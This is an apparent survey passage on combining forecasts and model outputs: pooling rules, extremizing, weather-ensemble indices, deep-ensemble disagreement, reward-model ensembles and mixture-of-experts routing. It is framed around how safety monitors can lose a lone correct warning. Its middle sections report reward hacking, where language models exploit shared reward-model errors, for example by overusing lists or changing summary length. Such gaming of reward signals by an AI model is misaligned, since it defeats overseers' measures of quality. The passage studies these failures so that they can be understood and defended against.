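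The advantage of logarithmic pools is less clear for forecasts by language models. Peng and colleagues took forecasts by 70 models from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions drawn from prediction markets and public datasets. They divided the models into overlapping groups and counted how often two weaker models together equalled or beat the best model in their group. Of 1,121 pairs, 70 did so with a simple average and 52 with an equally weighted logarithmic pool. Fitting the weights to earlier data raised the counts to 315 for the linear pool and 84 for the logarithmic one. The fitted weights did not have to add up to 1, so fitting could also correct forecasts that were too high overall.

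The gap was larger in Douven (2026), *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, where 15 models without web access answered 94 questions about events after their training data ended. The linear pool scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. The logarithmic pool did worse still. All three did worse than answering 50% every time would have. These models were often confident and wrong, and a logarithmic pool gives confident members more influence.

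A logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model from past questions, lowered the score to 0.241. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from any of those nine models lowered the combined forecast. A negative weight can improve the average score if the model's mistakes follow a pattern, but in a safety monitor it would make that model's warnings count as evidence of safety. If that model were also the only one able to recognise a rare harm, its correct warnings would make the monitor less likely to flag the harm.

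### How language-model forecasting systems combine their samples

A language model can give different probabilities each time it answers the same question, so forecasting systems often run it several times. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares several ways to combine ten forecasts for each question in a set from ForecastBench.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Trimmed mean of ten | 0.1142 |
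| Mean of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor model with web search | 0.1125 |
| Mean of ten, extremized with d = √3 | 0.1076 |

Averaging cut the score by 3.6%, and the kind of average made little difference. Extremizing the mean cut the score by a further 5.6%. The extremizing factor √3, about 1.73, comes from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden. Applying it to the linear pool of the seven monitors would lower the pooled probability from 0.153 to 0.049.

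The supervisor looks for disagreements among the ten forecasts, searches the web for information to settle them, and replaces the mean only when it is highly confident in the change. Two simpler versions did worse than the mean. A model that read the forecasts and wrote its own scored 0.1168, and one that had to choose the best of the ten scored 0.1191. The search probably helps because it can find evidence that none of the ten forecasts used.

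*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) confirms the benefit of averaging but not of extremizing. In a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model with web search, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 6.6%, but extremizing single runs with the same factor of √3 made it 1.7% worse. A factor that helps one system can therefore harm another, although the two tests of extremizing are not directly comparable, because extremizing magnifies the random error in a single run, which averaging ten runs mostly removes.

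Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, also found that averaging several runs helped and averaging their log-odds helped slightly more. Recalibrating the result gave no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy's main model. In preliminary tests, a language model that read the reasoning from every run but not the probabilities did worse than the plain mean. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that the median of five samples generally beats a single sample.

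Reasoning was more useful in Yuan and colleagues' main experiment. They trained a small model to revise forecasts on groups of related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The model improved the Brier score by 9.3% when given the forecaster's reasoning, but by only 2.7% when given just the questions and probabilities. Its lead over the average of ten runs was small enough to be due to chance. Still, the much smaller improvement without the reasoning suggests that two conflicting probabilities contain much less information than the arguments behind them.

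Repeated runs of one model mostly repeat its blind spots. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested which models should supply five forecasts per question, using 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best team had two forecasts from a model fine-tuned for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, replacing Grok 4 lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points, while replacing either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. The ranking comes from few questions and has no error margins, but it shows how a member that often disagrees can improve an average more than a more accurate one that agrees with the rest.

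Forecasting systems also limit how extreme a probability can be. Murphy's agent cannot submit a forecast below 2% or above 98%, and Aitchison and colleagues keep their pooled forecasts between 5% and 95%. These limits prevent an accidental veto and protect the score against confident mistakes, but they could also hide a warning about a rare harm. With a lower limit of 5%, the logarithmic pool of the seven monitors would be 5.1% with the warning and 5.0% without it.

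### A better score that catches nothing

Extremizing lowers the probability of any event whose pooled probability is below 50%, including the few that happen. *AIA Forecaster* acknowledges that it moves forecasts on the wrong side of 50% in the wrong direction. Extremizing is still worthwhile in a tournament, because most forecasts are on the right side. But when only one monitor in seven gives a correct warning, the pooled forecast will nearly always be on the wrong side.

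The previous section's example of a million records shows that a score can mislead badly. Only the seventh monitor can recognise the harm in 100 of the records, and it gives 90 true lone warnings and about 1,000 false ones. Suppose monitors give a probability of 0.02 in all other cases, and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. An alarm is then worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 1/21, or 4.8%.

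| Forecast | With a lone warning | With no warning | Total squared error | Harms caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.153 | 0.02 | 497.1 | 90 |
| Logarithmic pool, d = 2 | 0.003 | 0.0004 | 99.6 | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| True rates | 0.083 | 0.00001 | 92.6 | 90 |

Dividing the total squared error by a million gives the Brier score. By that measure the extremized pool is 80% better than the linear pool, yet it never raises an alarm and scores almost the same as a program that always answers 0. Nearly all its advantage comes from records without a warning, where its forecast of 0.0004 is closer to the truth than the linear pool's 0.02. Its total squared error is 399 lower on those records and only 1.5 higher on the lone warnings. A developer who tuned d to minimise the Brier score would therefore choose extremizing.

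The monitors' scores are partly at fault, since 0.02 is far too high for a record with no warning. A forecast that gave each pattern of scores its true rate of harm would catch the same 90 harms as the linear pool and get the best Brier score, but that score would be only 7% better than the score for ignoring every warning. The difference comes from 90 harmful records in a million. The test set of Yuan and colleagues has 1,587 questions, and a random sample of that many records would contain no harmful record about 85% of the time.

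Which pool performs better also depends on the scoring rule. For lone warnings, the linear pool's 0.153 has a better Brier score than the extremized 0.003 if more than 7.8% of the warnings are true. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecast by −ln of the probability it gave to what happened, the linear pool does better once 4.0% are true, because near-certainty in the wrong outcome is penalised more heavily. The threshold at which an alarm becomes worthwhile depends on the consequences of false alarms and missed events, so neither percentage should be read as that threshold.

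A good average score can therefore show that a pool is accurate on the kinds of questions that make up most of the test, but not that it preserves rare warnings. Scoring only the records that turned out to be harmful would not show this either, because a pool that always gave a probability of 1 would score perfectly. A fairer test is to collect all the lone warnings, true and false, and compare the pooled probability with the share that proved correct. This requires investigating many warnings, because even if the first 20 were all false, the underlying share of correct warnings could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level.

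### Storms that the average leaves out

Weather services have dealt with this problem on a large scale. They run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to produce an ensemble of forecasts. The ensemble mean usually has a smaller squared error than a single run, for the same reason that the linear pool does, but it can hide a storm in two ways.

A few runs may contain a storm that the rest do not. Suppose that six of 50 runs forecast 100 millimetres of rain for a town in a day and the other 44 average 5. The mean of all 50 is about 16 millimetres, which may be an ordinary wet day and which neither group predicts.

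The mean can also hide a storm that *every* run contains. Suppose ten runs each forecast winds of 30 metres per second at a different one of ten towns, and 8 metres per second at the other nine. The mean is 10.2 at every town, so a map of the mean shows no storm. *Reasoning Jury* found a similar problem with votes when models agreed that an argument was faulty but marked different steps.

Forecasters therefore also look at the share of runs that exceed a dangerous level, which is 12% in the rainfall example. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) goes further and compares the runs with what is normal for the place and season. Its model climate is a large set of forecasts for past years, made with the current model. Let F(q) be the share of today's runs that fall below the value that a share q of the model climate falls below. The Extreme Forecast Index (EFI) is

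EFI = (2/π) × ∫₀¹ (q − F(q)) / √(q(1 − q)) dq

If today's runs match the climate, F(q) equals q everywhere and the index is 0. If every run exceeds anything in the model climate, F(q) is 0 and the index is 1. The square root gives extra weight to the two ends of the distribution. According to ECMWF's guidance, values of 0.5 to 0.8 signal that unusual weather is likely, and higher values signal very unusual weather.

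The EFI can still miss a minority of extreme runs because it measures how far the whole ensemble has shifted. If six of the 50 runs exceed everything in the model climate and the other 44 match it, F(q) is 0.88q and the index is 0.12, far below 0.5.

ECMWF publishes a second index, the Shift of Tails (SOT), for this situation. For high values it is

SOT = (90th percentile of runs − 99th percentile of climate) / (99th percentile of climate − 90th percentile of climate)

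In the rainfall example, suppose the climate's 90th and 99th percentiles are 20 and 50 millimetres. The six wet runs put the ensemble's 90th percentile at 100 millimetres, so the index is (100 − 50)/(50 − 20), or about 1.7. A positive value means roughly a tenth or more of the runs exceed a level that the climate exceeds only 1% of the time. The index works like a k-of-n rule with k set to a tenth of the ensemble, so it would not show a storm that appeared in only two of the 50 runs.

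For the seven monitors, the same approach would mean reporting the highest score beside the pooled probability and comparing that score with scores on past harmless records. If a monitor gives 0.95 to only one harmless record in 1,000, its warning is unusual even when the average is not. But this comparison requires many past records. ECMWF can generate its baseline by running its model on past weather, whereas a developer may have few records of the harms that matter most. Runs of one weather model also share its errors, so a storm that the model cannot represent will appear in none of them.

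## Disagreement in ensembles of neural networks and reward models

Weather services look at the spread of a model's runs as well as their mean. A developer can do the same with a deep ensemble, which is a set of neural networks trained separately on the same data from different random starting points. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) describes averaging the networks' probabilities as the typical way to combine them, so a deep ensemble is usually a linear pool with equal weights. The average does not show whether the networks agreed, but a developer can check this by comparing their separate probabilities.

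### What the average conceals

Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is. For a probability p of harm, it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5. The entropy of an ensemble's average forecast splits exactly into two parts:

entropy of the mean prediction = mean entropy of the members + mutual information

An ensemble's uncertainty can be split into the uncertainty in each member's own prediction and the disagreement between members. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information, the measure of this disagreement, as the uncertainty about the answer that would disappear if one knew the right model. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues with formalising the split in 2018. It lists three common uses: choosing which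 examples people should label, withholding doubtful predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs.

| | Six monitors at 0.02, one at 0.95 | All seven at 0.153 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of harm | 0.153 | 0.153 |
| Entropy of the mean | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Mean entropy of the members | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Mutual information | 0.32 | 0 |

In the first ensemble, nearly three quarters of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. In the second, none of it does.

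The mutual information can also be broken down by member. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) describes it as the average divergence of the members' predictions from their pooled prediction, and the monitor at 0.95 accounts for 72% of that divergence. A simpler measure is the variance of the members' probabilities, which is the spread term in Krogh and Vedelsby's averaging formula. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) treats this variance as a loose counterpart of the mutual information.

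Mutual information is itself an average, so a single dissenting monitor raises it less in a larger ensemble. If 99 monitors gave 0.02 and one gave 0.95, it would be only 0.03 nats, about a tenth of the 0.32 for seven monitors. It also doesn't show which side raised the warning, because six monitors at 0.98 and one at 0.05 would produce the same 0.32. Mutual information can even be zero when no monitor knows the answer, as it would be if all seven gave 0.5 because none had seen anything like this record before. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* argues that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance.

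### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement gives no warning when all members make the same error. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove this in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* for models that score the quality of answers. Each score is the answer's true quality plus that member's error. Suppose five members all give an answer 8 out of 10. The answer may deserve the 8, or it may deserve a 3 and contain something that earns five undeserved points from every member. The scores are identical in both cases, so only an outside check can distinguish them, such as running any code the answer contains or comparing it with a known solution.

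Usually the members share part of their error and the rest is their own. Let S be the variance of the shared part and V the variance of each member's own part. If the parts are independent, then with k members

variance of the averaged error = S + V/k

average disagreement = V × (k − 1)/k

Averaging shrinks V but not S, and S does not contribute to the disagreement. Suppose each of five members has a total error variance of 1. If half of it is shared, the averaged error has a variance of 0.6 and the disagreement is 0.4. If nine tenths is shared, the variance rises to 0.92 while the disagreement falls to 0.08, so the members of the worse ensemble agree more.

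### Reward models and lone objections

Shared errors do the most damage when a system is searching for high scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. Developers then train a language model to write answers that score highly. The language model can get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes instead of writing better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking or overoptimisation.

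Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set makes overestimation worse. Afrin and Shihab show that the winner's score overstates its quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where K is the number of answers and v is the variance of the averaged error. This limit assumes that large errors are rare and leaves out any constant bias. With v at 0.6, it rises from 0.9 for two answers to 2.0 for 32.

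In this setting a warning takes the form of a low score, and the aggregation rule decides what happens when only one reward model gives one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining scores R₁ to Rₖ:

mean = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k

minimum = the lowest of R₁, R₂, …, Rₖ

variance-penalised score = mean − λ × variance of the scores

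The number λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against an answer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula:

combined score = −β ln(average of e^(−Rᵢ/β))

When β is very large, the result is the mean, and as β approaches 0, it becomes the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the result equals the variance-penalised score with λ = 1/(2β). The table applies the rules to three answers, each scored by five reward models.

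| Scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance-penalised, λ = 0.5 | Single formula, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, −2 | 1.2 | −2 | −0.08 | −0.46 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.68 | 0.22 |

The mean ranks both disputed answers above the one that all five members score fairly high. In the second row, high scores outweigh one low score. In the third, a high score from only one member lifts the answer's mean, which is what a successful hack of that member would look like. The minimum ranks both answers below the agreed one, because an answer needs a high score from every member to get a high minimum. As Coste and colleagues point out, one member that doesn't overrate the answer is therefore enough to prevent exploitation.

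The variance penalty also ranks both disputed answers below the agreed one, but it penalizes an answer as much for one unusually high score as for one unusually low score. It gives the third answer −1.68, which is below every member's score and far below the result for the answer that one member strongly disliked. Hahami and colleagues observe that the ensemble provides no grounds for a value below its lowest score. Their general formula avoids the problem by giving low scores the most weight. They still recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, where finer details of the distribution are hard to estimate. With five members, however, even the variance has a relative error of about 71%.

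Taking the minimum score has the same weakness as the any-flag rule, since every added member can cause false alarms. A single broken member can drag down the score of any answer, and a language model trained on the minimum could learn to write bland answers that no member scores low. Coste and colleagues acknowledge that such caution can reduce performance.

Taking the minimum also requires the members' scores to share a common zero. A reward model learns only which of two answers is better, so adding 10 to all its scores for a question would leave its choices unchanged. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues warn in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that this makes a minimum or median meaningless. A member whose scores were all 10 points lower than the others' would nearly always supply the minimum, and the other four would hardly affect the result. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding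 a term to the training objective that keeps each pair of scores centred near zero.

### Experiments since 2023

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a simulation. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, in place of people, to label pairs of answers, and trained much smaller reward models on its labels. In some runs they made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement among people. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds.

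In one test, a language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. With noisy labels, the answers chosen by the mean eventually got worse as the number of candidates grew, but those chosen by the minimum and the variance penalty did not. All three rules still did better than a single reward model, by up to about 75%. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty for drifting from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

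Eisenstein and colleagues used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and were less optimistic. They trained five language models from scratch and turned each into five reward models, for a total of 25 per task and model size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared their initial training with ones whose members did not. In one test, a single reward model or an ensemble picked the best of 64 summaries, and a larger reward model compared the choice with a summary from the original language model. The choice won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model. With the mean score of five reward models, it won 87.3% of the time if they shared their initial training and 90.0% if they did not. Using the lowest of the five scores instead gave 88.3% with the more varied ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues found this minimum rule inferior overall, although it was slightly ahead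 of the mean for the smallest models on this task.

Eisenstein and colleagues also found five reward hacks that ensembles did not prevent, because all the members gave them high scores. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data were formatted as lists, but after training against the ensemble, a chatbot used lists in roughly half of its answers. Summaries rewarded for quality doubled in length, while those rewarded for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors. They suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way when answers move far from the training data.

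*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) still preferred the minimum, partly for its simplicity. Later results suggest that combining models slows reward hacking without stopping it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a new reward model in each of four rounds and tried both the mean and the minimum of the successive models. A small amount of overoptimisation remained with either method. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgement of four language models, and it kept rising during long training runs even after accuracy on school mathematics had begun to fall.

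Afrin and Shihab compared the rules directly, using five judges that each scored 32 answers to school mathematics problems. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 44 of the 120 test problems. The mean picked a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each, and the best single judge for nine. A difference of one problem is too small to show which rule is better, and the model that wrote the answers was weak, with only 3% of them correct.

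Better estimates of disagreement may not help much either. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble, and none was consistently best. The size and initial training of the underlying model mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show which method best limits reward hacking. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05), but that unusual answers tended to be worse when the models disagreed more (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore more useful for flagging unusual answers than for penalizing every answer.

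### Averaging people before there is a model

An objection can disappear before anyone builds an ensemble, because reward models usually learn from many people's comparisons without a record of who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on university admissions. Most users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

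Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and costs each of the others one point. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, yet the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by this kind of win rate. They call it the Borda count, after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot:

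Borda count of an answer = average probability that a rater prefers it to another answer

The Borda count reflects how often people object to an answer, but largely not how much the answer affects them. It ranks answers in the same order as their average benefit if the hidden differences affect all answers alike. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

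Adding reward models doesn't solve this, because they all learn from the same pooled labels. If 15% of raters consider an action harmful, seven well-trained networks may each assign a probability of about 0.15 that it is harmful. This nearly matches the right-hand column of the entropy table, where their predictions agree and the raters' conflict is counted as ordinary uncertainty within each network.

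Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained a model to give each answer a distribution of possible scores. A cautious developer can rank answers by the low end of the distribution. They tested this on a dataset in which some comparisons rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful, and counted how often each model preferred the harmful response.

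| Training data and scoring | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of the distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, lowest 1% of the distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pooling judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness weakened the objections to harmful responses. Scoring each response by the low end of its predicted score distribution recovered about half of what was lost, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. Scoring by the distribution's average did worse than predicting a single score. The model trained only on harmlessness rejected far more jailbreaks than low-end scoring did, so a developer who knows which raters were judging harm should keep their labels separate. The experiment tested only how reward models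 rank responses, not how a chatbot trained with them would behave.

### Rare cases and small groups

The evidence is mixed on whether averaging networks improves common cases but worsens rare ones. *FAIR-Ensemble* (2023) reports substantial gains for minority groups and for the classes that a single network handled worst, even though all the networks had the same design. It recommends adding networks even after average accuracy stops rising, because the weakest groups may still benefit.

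Schweighofer and colleagues tested how averaging the predictions of ten networks affects gaps between groups of people, using 15 tests on face photographs and chest X-rays. Averaging improved performance in every test but widened some gaps, mainly where single networks already treated the groups unequally. When the networks classified people as younger or older than 40, for example, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points but widened the gap in detection rates between men and women by 1.7 points. A few other gaps narrowed.

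Both findings can be true, because a small group may gain accuracy while a larger one gains more. Schweighofer and colleagues trace the uneven gains to differences between groups in how much the networks' predictions vary from one another, since averaging cannot cancel a mistake that all the networks make. Adjusting the decision thresholds for each group made the results fairer without losing the performance gain.

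Better results for a group as a whole are little evidence that an ensemble will correctly handle a case that only one network recognises, because most of the networks are then wrong and their average usually is too.

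## How routers choose which experts and models run

A router saves computation by choosing in advance which parts of a system will run. Inside a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks experts for each token, while other routers pick a complete model for each request. The parts that aren't picked produce no output for a developer to inspect. By contrast, an ensemble that averages its networks' predictions runs every network, so a developer can still inspect a prediction that differs from the rest.

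### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A token reaches the layer as a list of numbers, h, that represents the token and its context. The layer then takes five steps:

1. The router multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row per expert. The result, g = Wh, contains one number per expert.
2. A fixed function turns each number into a positive score.
3. The router selects the k experts with the highest scores.
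4. It divides each selected score by the sum of the selected scores, which gives weights that add up to 1.
5. The selected experts process h, and the layer outputs the weighted sum of their results.

Suppose experts A, B and C have scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, all other experts score lower, and k is 2. A gets a weight of 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 and B gets 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. C does not run, and the output would be the same if C had scored 0.01 or 0.29. At 0.31, C would replace B. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) also notes that in the standard design, unselected experts contribute neither outputs nor scores.

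When three monitors vote, a log can keep the outvoted monitor's output. When a router skips expert C, a developer can log C's score of 0.20, but this is only the router's estimate of how useful C would be, made without running C. Running C afterwards would produce another list of numbers, not a warning. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast in *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* between Bayesian ensembles, which combine several models' uncertainty, and mixture-of-experts models, which simply delegate.

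Current open models run only a small fraction of their experts for each token. The figures below come from DeepSeek (2026), a Chinese AI company, and *GC-MoE K3* (2026), which describes the Kimi K3 model. Shared experts are extra experts that run for every token.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Share selected | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 1 |
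| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 1.8% | 2 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats the selection in 61 layers, so a token passes through 366 of 23,424 routed experts.

### Keeping every expert busy

Without a correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts. Hernanz (2026), in *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, explains that those experts then learn from more data and receive even more tokens, while the rest learn little. An early remedy was to add random noise to the scores during training. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, C outscores B about 24% of the time and gets some training.

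Another remedy adds a penalty to the training objective, called a load-balancing loss:

load-balancing loss = n × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + fₙPₙ)

Here n is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of selections that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. With four equally used experts, the loss is 4 × 4 × 0.25² = 1. If three experts each handle 33% of the selections and the fourth handles a rare subject that makes up the other 1%, the loss rises to 1.31, even though that split may be sensible.

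Training reduces the loss by changing the probabilities. Lowering a busy expert's average probability by 0.01 cuts the loss by 0.013, while raising the rare-subject expert's by 0.01 adds only 0.0004. Reducing the loss therefore moves ordinary tokens to the rare-subject expert, which gets more training, but mostly on other subjects.

Most recent open models balance their experts with a bias instead, and some add a small balancing loss. The router selects experts by score plus bias, then calculates their weights from the scores alone. After each training step, the bias falls by a fixed amount for every overloaded expert and rises by the same amount for every underloaded one. If B's bias is −0.06 and C's is +0.06, their adjusted scores are 0.24 and 0.26, so C runs in B's place. C's weight is then 0.20/0.60 = 0.33. DeepSeek changes each bias by 0.001 per step, so two biases take 60 steps to move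 0.12 apart.

The bias is the same for every token. A positive bias helps a rarely chosen expert run on text about its own subject, but it also makes the expert run on unrelated tokens for which it scored just below the cut-off. A negative bias can keep a frequently chosen expert from running on a token that needs it.

Balancing does not always work, and Hernanz collects reports of overloaded experts from several large models. In Nemotron 3 Ultra, the busiest expert in the first mixture-of-experts layer received 4.8 times an even share early in training and about 12 times later, although the typical layer stayed near 1.2. The developers of MiMo-V2.6 stopped training its router during reinforcement learning after one expert reached 16 times its even share. In a model with about 60 billion parameters, the experts in the lowest layers received so little training signal that their weights shrank.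 Disabling them eventually made little difference to the model, which suggests that an expert can run and still contribute almost nothing.

Experts that never run seem to be rare in finished models. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) recorded routing over 500,000 tokens each of encyclopaedia text and code. In a model with 35 billion parameters, no layer had more than one expert that never ran. The less-used half of the experts still received 11% of the routing weight on encyclopaedia text and 19% on code.

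However, a router can use an expert often even when the model doesn't depend on it. *Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) removed the balancing bias from Kimi-VL, a model that reads images and text. The number of experts used only for images fell from 144 to 53, but no test score changed by more than five points, which was within the noise for 120 questions. Balancing had created most of these apparent image specialists without making the model depend on them. A developer who sees an expert activate on dangerous requests should therefore test how the model behaves without it before treating it as a detector.

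### How much text to balance over

Balancing can apply within a single passage or across thousands of passages, and this choice may matter more than the formula. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts. Each model had 32 experts and selected four per token, so an ideal router could give each language its own four experts.

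Suppose a passage is entirely in Hindi. If the load must be even within that passage, all 32 experts have to process Hindi. If the load only has to be even across a batch with equal amounts of all eight languages, the four Hindi experts can process the whole passage, and every expert still gets the same load.

Falke and colleagues compared four balancing methods in 98 configurations and found only small differences between them once balancing covered enough passages. They then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, balancing over 4, 16 or 64 passages. All of these models used their experts about equally evenly, but those balanced over more passages predicted text better. The improvement was largest on specialised material such as scientific papers and mathematics, which suggests that balancing over few passages is worst for less common subjects.

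Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain the problem mathematically in *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training*. If one batch needs only expert A and the next needs only expert B, the load-balancing loss is 2 for each batch, the worst possible value with two experts. Averaged over both batches, the load is even and the loss would be 1. Their method therefore keeps a running average of the router's probabilities and penalises imbalance in that average. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) add in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that a balancing loss trains the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common, which in a small batch may be their subject.

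Developers still use some limited balancing to keep training stable. DeepSeek adds a loss with a weight of 0.0001 to prevent extreme imbalance within a passage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a weight five times as large, chosen to keep the load balanced even on data unlike the main training data. But this balancing also spreads unusual passages over more experts.

Even perfect balancing over all the training data does not give a very rare subject its own expert. With an even load, each routed expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs on 1.56% of tokens. If one kind of dangerous content makes up 0.01% of tokens and a single expert processes all of it, more than 99% of the tokens that expert processes will still be something else. The falke experiment avoided this problem by giving every language an equal share of the data.

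### Shared experts and dropped tokens

A shared expert processes every token whatever the router chooses, so a token sent to unsuitable routed experts still gets the shared expert's contribution. This limits the damage from a bad choice but cannot replace knowledge stored only in a skipped expert. The Beam model has no shared experts.

DeepSeek also bypasses the learned router in the first three layers, where a fixed formula assigns experts based only on the token's identity. A rare word always reaches the same experts in these layers, regardless of their load. But "delete" also reaches the same experts whether the user wants to delete a draft or a company's only backup, because only later layers can choose experts based on context.

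Expert-choice routing reverses the selection, so each expert takes a fixed number of tokens from the batch, starting with those that score highest for it. This keeps the load even, and a single token about a rare subject can rank first for the expert that specializes in that subject. But an unusual token may rank too low with every expert to be selected, and it then passes through the layer unchanged. Which experts process a token, if any, also depends on the other tokens in the batch.

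Capacity limits cause a similar problem when the router chooses experts for each token. Suppose the router sends each of 1,000 tokens to one of ten experts, and no expert may process more than 125 tokens, which is 1.25 times an even share. If 200 tokens go to the same expert, it processes 125 and drops the other 75, which pass through the layer without being processed by any expert. A long document about one unusual subject is more likely to overload an expert than text on a mixture of subjects. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports one configuration in which the busiest expert received about seven times an even share within small batches. With the same capacity limit, that expert would drop about 82% of its tokens.

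Falke and colleagues found that capacity limits prevented experts from specialising, and that the harm from dropped tokens outweighed the benefit of balancing over more text. Hernanz studied a design that follows DeepSeek-V3 and has no capacity limit, so every token reaches all the experts the router selects for it.

### When the router skips a useful expert

In *Seeing but Not Thinking*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied models that could solve a mathematics problem given as text but failed when the same problem was in an image. They turned 500 written problems into clear images in three styles. Qwen3-VL, a model with 30 billion parameters, solved 92.8% of the text versions and 87.4% to 89.0% of the images. When it failed only on the image, about 70% of the failures were reasoning errors and the rest were reading errors.

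Xu and colleagues then looked for experts that ran much more often on mathematics than on general text, and found most of them in the middle layers. In those layers, the router chose different experts for an image than for the same problem in text. The styles with the largest differences also had the lowest accuracy. They explain this as routing distraction, in which the image leads the router away from the experts needed for the reasoning.

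To test this, they raised the router's scores for the relevant experts while three models answered questions from six benchmarks. As a control, they raised the scores of randomly chosen experts by the same amount. They also forced the relevant experts to the top of the ranking. The table shows average accuracy.

| Change to the router's scores | Kimi-VL | Qwen3-VL | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|
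| None | 28.7% | 59.2% | 47.9% |
| Moderate increase, relevant experts | 31.0% | 60.7% | 49.1% |
| Moderate increase, random experts | 27.8% | 56.3% | 47.1% |
| Relevant experts forced to the top | 29.4% | 56.4% | 44.7% |

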